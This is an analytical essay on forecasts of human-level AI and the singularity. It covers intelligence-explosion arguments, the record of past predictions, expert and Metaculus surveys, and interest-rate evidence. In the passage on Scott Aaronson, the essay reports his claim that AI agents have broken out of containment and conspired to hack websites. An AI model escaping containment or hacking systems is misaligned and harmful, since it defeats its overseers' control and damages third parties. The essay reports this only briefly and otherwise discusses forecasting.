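where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the machine and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. If effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², which leads to a vertical asymptote. Bostrom defends the falling recalcitrance with Moore's Law, on the assumption that a roughly constant effort kept it going. Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing.

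Doubling the number of components on a chip takes more effort than it used to, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit. Over those four decades or so, the number of components rose about a millionfold. If the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, the effort behind each additional component fell more than 50,000-fold. So for hardware, Bostrom's assumption was nearly right. Thorstad's other objection to it still stands, because a chip with a million times as many components isn't a million times as intelligent.

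The 2026 evidence does not meet Thorstad's central demand. METR measured one increase in speed at one company, which, like the example of Turing, is local evidence. Nobody has observed AI improving itself through many generations without more chips and people. But superintelligence might need far less growth than the hundredfold or thousandfold rise he has in mind. Thorstad makes a good case against being confident in a very large intelligence explosion, but a weaker case against a short gap.

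### Slow adoption

Even if AI became superintelligent quickly, the world might take a long time to use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish three stages, which are invention of new methods, innovation (turning them into useful products) and diffusion (the spread of those products). In an example from Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides on the same theory, Narayanan adds a fourth stage, in which people and institutions adapt to the technology they have adopted.

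According to a summary of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous to trail decades behind what AI can do, because organizations and regulators change slowly. Even after a model passes a medical exam, for example, hospitals still have to fit it into their work.

This objection hardly applies to the self-improvement loop. The companies that develop AI are also its most eager users, and they don't need anyone's permission to use it in their own research. An early takeoff could therefore happen inside a few companies while most of the economy was still working out how to use the previous generation of models.

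In his July 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that prospect seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. He also said that AI researchers and programmers had faced the problem of adapting before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising. Kapoor had restated the general view in January on Future Knowledge's *AI As Normal Technology*, describing AI as a powerful technology that human institutions shape. Both can expect slow effects without denying that superintelligence could come early.

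Economists offer a reason why those effects could stay small for a long time. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that people still do. American output per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, computers and the internet spread. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but that this may take decades. (He finished the paper before Anthropic approached him, and has worked there since the end of June.) The economist Tyler Cowen argues, in a talk posted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), that human bottlenecks will limit the increase in annual growth to about half a percentage point.

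Between 2026 and 2045, growth of 2% a year would raise output per person by 46%, growth of 2.5% by 60%, and growth of 5% by 153%. Even 5% growth would be much slower than Hanson's doublings in weeks or months. If Cowen is right, there will be no singularity by 2045, in the sense of technological change too fast to foresee, regardless of what AI can do in the laboratory.

The strongest reply is that weak links slow progress only while people have to do the work. AI with capable robots could build its own factories and set up new firms rather than wait for old ones to reorganize. That would require physical production to speed up too, and little that has happened in 2026 suggests that it will. Second Thoughts calls AI revenue very high for such a young technology but very low for what the models could already do. Better models have therefore weakened the objections to early human-level AI much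 more than the objections to rapid effects on the world.

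## How accurate have past predictions been?

Enthusiasts have been naming dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of those dates have passed without it. Skeptics have named fewer dates, but over the past fifteen years they have badly underestimated AI. To compare the two sides fairly, we need to check exactly what each person predicted, whether the date has passed, and whether the prediction is worded clearly enough to judge.

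### The enthusiasts' dates

The most quoted failed prediction is by Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the prediction's usual date, 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as face-to-face service.

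Simon's prediction was still wrong, because machines could do only a small part of human work in 1985. Comparative advantage can leave people with work even if machines are better at everything, so his description of who would have a job didn't limit what he predicted machines could do.

I. J. Good's predictions were wrong more than once. In 1962 he guessed that human-level AI and the intelligence explosion after it would come in 1978. By 1970 he had postponed his date by 16 years and expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

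| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962 | Human-level AI and an intelligence explosion | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computers match the brain, with a singularity within four years | 2021, then 2025 | Wrong |
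| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Goertzel, 2006 | A positive singularity, if people really try | 2016 | None possible |
| Musk, 2024 | Human-level AI | 2025 | Wrong |

The failed predictions in this table are good evidence that Simon and Good were overconfident, but weak evidence about Kurzweil's date. Until human-level AI exists, the only predictions of its arrival that we can check are those that have failed. The table would therefore show the same failures whether human-level AI arrives in 2029 or 2129.

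The record of early predictions also contains errors. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser finds plenty of reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years.

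Many computer scientists were more cautious than Simon and Good. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. That was too early, but for most of that range the error was much smaller than Simon's or Good's.

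### Is it always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint of any range. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). One explanation is that a date about twenty years off is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them in their present career.

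The experts often disagreed by fifty years. The spread of their predictions looked almost identical to that of the non-experts, and much like that of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people learn to forecast well by repeating a task and finding out quickly whether they were right, and nobody working on human-level AI gets that kind of feedback.

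This is a reason to distrust expert authority, but as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge, it doesn't show that experts are no more accurate than non-experts. The published predictions are also a skewed sample. People who think human-level AI is at least a century away have little reason to publish a date, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

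A prediction of "twenty years away" has to be right at some point. For someone writing in 2012, 16 to 25 years ahead meant 2028 to 2037, which now looks quite reasonable. It is more revealing to check whether a forecaster keeps the same date as it approaches. Good's date was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. Kurzweil's has stayed at 2029, which was 24 years away when his book came out in 2005 and is three years away now. Armstrong and Sotala also use his Turing-test prediction as an example of one that anyone can check without rewording it.

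A 2012 paper draws a useful distinction between grind and insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long a lot of hard work will take, but bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. The paper's example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce the machine-verified proof that VentureBeat reported.

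Armstrong and Sotala criticized forecasters who predicted human-level AI from faster computers without showing that no new insights were needed. The criticism was fair in 2012, but extrapolating from hardware has since worked better than they had reason to expect, because most of the progress in language models, apart from the transformer, has come from more computing power and many small improvements.

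### Do people expect it just in time to save them?

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, suggested in 2007 that people tend to predict the singularity will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who predicted human minds would be copied into computers tended to expect it around the time they would turn seventy.

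Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die, and compared that date with the predicted one. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%). If the differences had been spread evenly over thirty years in either direction, about 17% would have been that close by chance, so there is hardly any pattern.

A weaker version of the law may still hold: people may prefer dates they can hope to see. This is hard to test because any early date from a young forecaster fits it. Kurzweil's 2045 isn't an obvious example, since he would be 97 then.

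### The doubters' record

Skeptics seldom give a date, so the best evidence on their accuracy comes from a tournament that required everyone to give probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and others were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics.

One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely the two groups had thought this result was, and how likely they had thought three results on standard tests of language models were.

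| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by much more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI. The evidence is a good deal weaker than that because the results weren't independent. Better language models probably explain most of them.

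The forecasters were far too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is mild evidence in favor of extrapolating, though the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

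AI researchers have also made forecasts without a consistent bias. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked the milestones that researchers had dated in a survey and found that their predictions were too early on six and too late on six, usually by a little. So the doubters' poor results in 2022 may not be typical of AI forecasters.

The tournament's most relevant question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is still open. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Relying on one person's opinion is an odd way to settle the question, but it should produce an answer.

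### Scott Aaronson's change of mind

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, has examined his own mistakes more openly than most skeptics. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) wrote that he wasn't convinced the singularity would arrive before 2300. His guess, if forced to make one, was that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

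His main reason was that researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions. In his own field, people could state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it, and even the greatest mathematicians could say little about how far away a solution was. He had also worked on AI, programming a team of soccer-playing robots, but he learned little about intelligence from it, though he learned a lot about passing a ball.

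Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge. Not knowing how to build an AI makes the task feel very hard, but that feeling isn't evidence that it will take a long time. He wrote that powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a hundred years off and when it was five years off. Yudkowsky was right, but his point applies equally to anyone who feels sure that AI is close.

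In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson recalled telling Yudkowsky on a 2009 podcast that human-level AI might plausibly take thousands of years. He had thought of this as extreme uncertainty, but in practice he had demanded proof from people who predicted a dramatic change and not from people who predicted that things would stay the same.

Aaronson also had a partial defense. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but neural networks instead improved as companies made them bigger. Kurzweil had come closer, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson couldn't believe a sound method lay behind them. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said in the comments that he shared this doubt about Kurzweil's methods. But he admitted that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own, and that he was increasingly leaning towards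 Kurzweil's side.

By September 2026 Aaronson had gone much further, writing in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed (Aaronson, 2026). He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He says that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize problems. He says all of this has now happened, and he refuses to invent a new test. He now says that he was wrong about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that Yudkowsky was right.

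Aaronson admirably holds himself to a standard set in advance, and an estimate of "centuries or millennia" looks indefensible in 2026. But his colleagues chose these events as warning signs of a takeoff, so their occurrence doesn't show that a takeoff has begun. When Aaronson says the singularity has started, he means roughly what Altman does, that the process is under way.

### Shane Legg's 2028

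Shane Legg has kept nearly the same date for longer than almost anyone except Kurzweil. At the end of 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but the mean of his probability distribution was 2028 because he saw a substantial chance that AGI would take until the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

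He thought computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and predicted a supercomputer capable of about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and one passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. He also expected work on deep neural networks and related methods to produce, within ten years, software that could do the job of the brain's cortex. The methods that later succeeded were from the same family but weren't the particular ones he listed.

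In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman questioned the 90%, asking why Legg was so confident when others with similar knowledge, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed with him. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar dates, but conceded that this sample might be biased. Shulman had a good point, because even an accurate central date wouldn't show that such a narrow range was justified.

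Legg's forecast was unusual at the time. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) recalls that most people then thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if it was possible at all. His later statements have been very consistent:

- In October 2023 he repeated that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it hadn't happened by then, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*.
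- In March 2024 he stood by the same odds, but told a group of attendees at the SXSW festival that practical deployment was "decades away", because AI still had to get cheaper and robotics had to mature.
- In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.
- In September 2026 he was still comfortable with that figure, as CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* relates.
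- On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg.

Minimal AGI is an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can do, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. His 2009 phrase, "roughly human level", could fit either description. If he had meant full AGI, his forecast would have moved later, to the early 2030s, which is still inside his original range.

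It took a lot of good news to keep the date at 2028. Each year that passes without human-level AI should, on its own, lower the chance of getting it by a fixed deadline. Suppose that in 2009 Legg gave 5% to the years before 2018 and spread another 45% evenly over 2018 to 2028. By the end of 2026, about 42% of his probability would have gone to years in which it didn't arrive. The chance of its arriving in 2027 would then be only about 7%:

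4.1% / (100% − 41.8%) ≈ 7%

His actual estimate is about nine times that, so nearly all of his current confidence must come from what AI systems have done since 2009 rather than from the forecast's age.

Luck could also explain his success so far. The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied were spread so widely that somebody was bound to be close, whatever the true date. Legg's forecast is also not independent of Kurzweil's, since he became interested in AGI after reading one of Kurzweil's books in 2001 and accepted its argument that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. If both forecasts prove right, that will be one success for extrapolating those trends, not two. On the other hand, Legg published his forecast before he had a company to promote.

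In 2009 Legg also predicted that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does". When executives at NVIDIA and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he was among those who said it was too early to declare it.

### Nobody has tested a gap

Past predictions of arrival dates support wide ranges more than they support moving every forecast in one direction. Simon and Good were decades too early, while the superforecasters of 2022 were surprised within three years. There is almost no record of predictions about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence being tested. Good and Yudkowsky both expected an intelligence explosion soon after human-level AI, but human-level AI didn't come when they expected, so that part of their prediction remains untested.

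Forecasters' accuracy on other questions doesn't help much in judging their predictions about the singularity. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Legg could be right about 2027 and still have no special insight into takeoff, because trends in computing power and data provide little evidence about how strongly AI will speed up its own development.

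Aaronson also discussed this later stage in his 2008 post. Above a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only faster or slower, so he doubted that superhuman minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. He thought people might still follow events by replaying them in extreme slow motion. That would be a much milder singularity than Vinge's. Aaronson has given up his forecast of centuries or millennia, but nothing in 2026 tested this argument.

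Legg's estimate that full AGI will follow minimal AGI by three to six years may be the first forecast of this kind that can be checked. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, his estimate puts full AGI between 2030 and 2033. Checking it would require agreement on when minimal AGI arrived, and superintelligence would still be a further step.

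## What do forecasters expect now?

Most current forecasts give human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2030 and 2050. The date depends a good deal on who answered and how the pollster defined the milestone. Forecasts of the gap are much rarer and vary even more, from a little over two years to more than twenty.

### When will human-level AI arrive?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the results, uses one of the most exact definitions of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median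 expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption and lowers these chances to about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

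The panel has probably underestimated the pace of progress. It also forecast METR's time horizon at a stricter success rate of 80%, and both groups expected the best AI to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8, before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030. If this time horizon doubles every 131 days, as the 50% version has since 2023, it will go from three hours to eight in about six months.

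The panel's experts also disagree with one another. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI solved one in September 2026. The superforecasters' dates call for extra caution because this group underestimated the last 18 months of progress by more than the experts did, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

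AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the newest survey, it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analyzed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts don't reflect later advances. The response rate was 10%, and AI Impacts thinks the sample underrepresents the leading companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

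The forecast date in this series of surveys was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The researchers would probably name an earlier year if asked again today, though nobody knows how much earlier.

On Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, the median dates in late October 2026 were September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for general AI. Metaculus defines each by a list of tests. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old Atari game quickly. The tests for general AI include a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car. These dates are early partly because an AI could pass all of these tests and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

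The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. But 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon.

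| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–31 |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
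| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, if this century | 2047 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The researchers named an earlier year than the panel, 2042, even though their milestone is harder, since it includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. They also answered over a year earlier, when AI had made less progress. The difference must come mostly from who was asked or how the questions were worded.

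Forecasts vary with who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Their median was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. Portfolio notes that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. People who choose to forecast AI may also expect more progress than most people do. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier survey, about AI progress in 2025, gave a median date of 2030 for AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task.

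### The view from 2009

The survey that Goertzel helped run at a 2009 AGI conference shows how much expectations have changed. It had only 21 participants. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for AI passing a Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Elhefnawy (2010) counted individual answers and found that a third expected Nobel-quality science from AI by the 2020s. Eleven expected superhuman intelligence by the 2040s, while nine answered "never".

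*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that participants agreed superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as the other milestones, but disagreed on the order of the rest. One participant thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than a Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass for a person. Kurzweil makes the same point about his own threshold.

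People who attend a conference on AGI are likely to think AGI is feasible. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, most of the academics polled didn't work on AGI. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The 2009 group was therefore far more optimistic than the rest of the field. By 2024, a broad sample of researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by about the date the 2009 group had given for the Turing test, so mainstream forecasts are now as optimistic as that group's were, or slightly more so.

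### How wording moves the date

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the even-chance date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

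Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering the occupations question, researchers had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of everything a job involves. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but a 69-year gap seems too large for that to explain. In the newest survey the dates are still 56 years apart, at 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

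Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. Half the researchers named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed dates such as 10, 20 or 50 years ahead. On the tasks question, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, proposes pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individuals disagree. That would be more honest than a headline of 2047, but pooling can't show which question people understood better.

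Both questions were about what is possible, not what employers adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute counts an AI system only once customers can buy it for no more than a set price and most of its panel agrees that it qualifies. A company could use human-level AI in its own research for a year before selling it, and the system wouldn't count during that year. What AI can do inside one company matters more for dating a takeoff than what customers can buy.

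Defining an outcome by the panel's later opinion can also cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report after a critic pointed out that it had treated forecasts of how many panelists would later choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario. Even if every panelist thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, it doesn't follow that 30% of them will later say it happened.

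### Forecasts of the gap

Few surveys ask how long superintelligence will take to follow human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 survey in which experts expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. They also estimated the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. AI Impacts has asked researchers much the same question since 2016. Since 2021, Metaculus has asked its users to estimate the gap in months, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021).

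| Who answered | From | To | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2012–13 | Human-level AI | AI far better than people in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines able to do every task | AI vastly better than people in all professions | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | The same | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
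| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
| Metaculus, November 2024 | Weakly general AI | Superintelligence | Median 42 months |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The same | The same | Median 33 months |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | The same | The same | Median 28 months |

The researchers' figures for vastly better AI suggest a median gap of 20 to 25 years, longer than Kurzweil's 16. But they thought a dramatic acceleration of technology was more likely than vastly superhuman AI over the same period, and the acceleration is closer to what a singularity means. These views are consistent because many fast copies of a human-level AI could speed up technology a great deal.

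Grace and colleagues also described the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer was "about even". They conclude from the three questions together that the typical researcher didn't expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a serious possibility. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, describes the field as still divided.

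The Metaculus forecast has the opposite problem, because it starts counting at weakly general AI. If weakly general AI falls short of human level, the gap from human-level AI should be shorter than the forecast. The median fell by a third in the two years between casens's 2024 question and the latest version, but the middle half of the forecasts still ranges from 8 months to almost 10 years.

The 28-month forecast also doesn't fit the site's other forecasts very well. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI. The mismatch may simply be because different people answered the two questions, since 357 have forecast the gap and about 1,900 the date of general AI, and nobody has to make the two forecasts agree.

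Individual advocates mostly give shorter gaps than any of these groups. Goertzel gives one and a half to three years, and the original AI 2027 scenario gives about a year. Its authors now expect the crucial acceleration in 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked one question that covers both the arrival and the gap. It uses statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, which ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Level 10 is about as close to a singularity as a survey like this is likely to cover. On average, the experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching that level by 2040, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

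### Do interest rates rule it out?

Investors also make forecasts and bet their own money on them. If people were sure that AI would make them vastly richer within ten years, they would have little reason to save, and many would want to borrow against their future wealth, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because they would again have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* and concluded from the low long-term rates of the time that markets expected neither outcome in the next 30 years.

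Economists usually write the relationship as

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, ρ is people's impatience (including the risk that they won't be alive to spend the money) and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year goes with an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% with a rate of 21%.

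The argument is good evidence that investors aren't sure of an early singularity, but it is much weaker against a moderate probability. A bond pays a fixed sum. If a singularity comes first, that sum is worth almost nothing to its owner, who is either immensely rich or dead. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that no singularity comes. If investors think one has probability p of arriving before the bond matures in T years, it can raise the yearly interest rate by at most

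−ln(1 − p) / T

however explosive the growth. Starting from 3%, this gives:

| Chance of a singularity before the bond matures | Highest 30-year rate | Highest 10-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 10.7% | 26.0% |

A 20% chance within 30 years would add less than one percentage point to the rate, which would be hard to tell apart from the effects of government borrowing or AI companies raising money for data centers. Shorter-term bonds are more informative about the earliest dates. If most investors agreed with AI 2027 and expected explosive growth to follow, ten-year rates would be far higher than they are.

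Investors might also expect human-level AI soon without expecting explosive growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Only people in the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year, even if AI progressed rapidly. On Metaculus, the median forecast from 35 people was 7.4% world growth five years after AGI. That would be extraordinary by past standards, but at that rate the economy would still take almost ten years to double. On these views, low interest rates are evidence against rapid economic effects but provide little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

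Markets may also be wrong. Bond traders aren't experts on AI, and those who do expect a singularity can't easily profit from the belief. They can bet that interest rates will rise, but they make money in time to enjoy it only if other investors come to expect a singularity before it arrives. Otherwise, the winnings come when money matters least. So traders have less incentive to correct this kind of mistake than, say, a wrong forecast of next year's inflation.

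### From two forecasts to one probability

A forecast of the singularity needs both a probability for the arrival of human-level AI and one for the length of the gap. If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2035 and the gap is under ten years, the singularity comes by the end of 2045. Therefore

P(singularity by 2045) ≥ P(arrival by 2035) × P(gap under 10 years, given arrival by 2035)

Two sets of illustrative inputs give very different results:

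| Arrival by 2035 | Gap under ten years | Singularity by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | At least 30% |
| 20% | 30% | At least 6% |

Some people hold views close to each pair of inputs, though neither pair is anyone's actual forecast. The lower pair's probability of arrival is slightly higher than the expert panel's, which was about 20% by 2039. Its probability for the gap is close to that of the 2023 researchers, whose answers of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty suggest 25–30% within ten. Metaculus users' forecasts are more optimistic than the higher pair. They give a 75% chance of weakly general AI by November 2029 and a 75% chance that superintelligence takes less than 117 months after that. If the two are independent, these forecasts imply at least a 56% chance of superintelligence by August 2039.

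The results are lower bounds because the multiplication leaves out two ways the singularity could arrive by 2045. Human-level AI could come after 2035 with a shorter gap, or well before 2035 with a longer one, as in Kurzweil's forecast of arrival in 2029 and a 16-year gap. A 10% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2036 and 2040, with a 45% chance in that case that the gap is under five years, would add 4.5 percentage points. A 20% chance that it arrives by 2030, with a 10% chance in that case of a gap of 10 to 15 years, would add another 2, raising the 30% to 36.5%.

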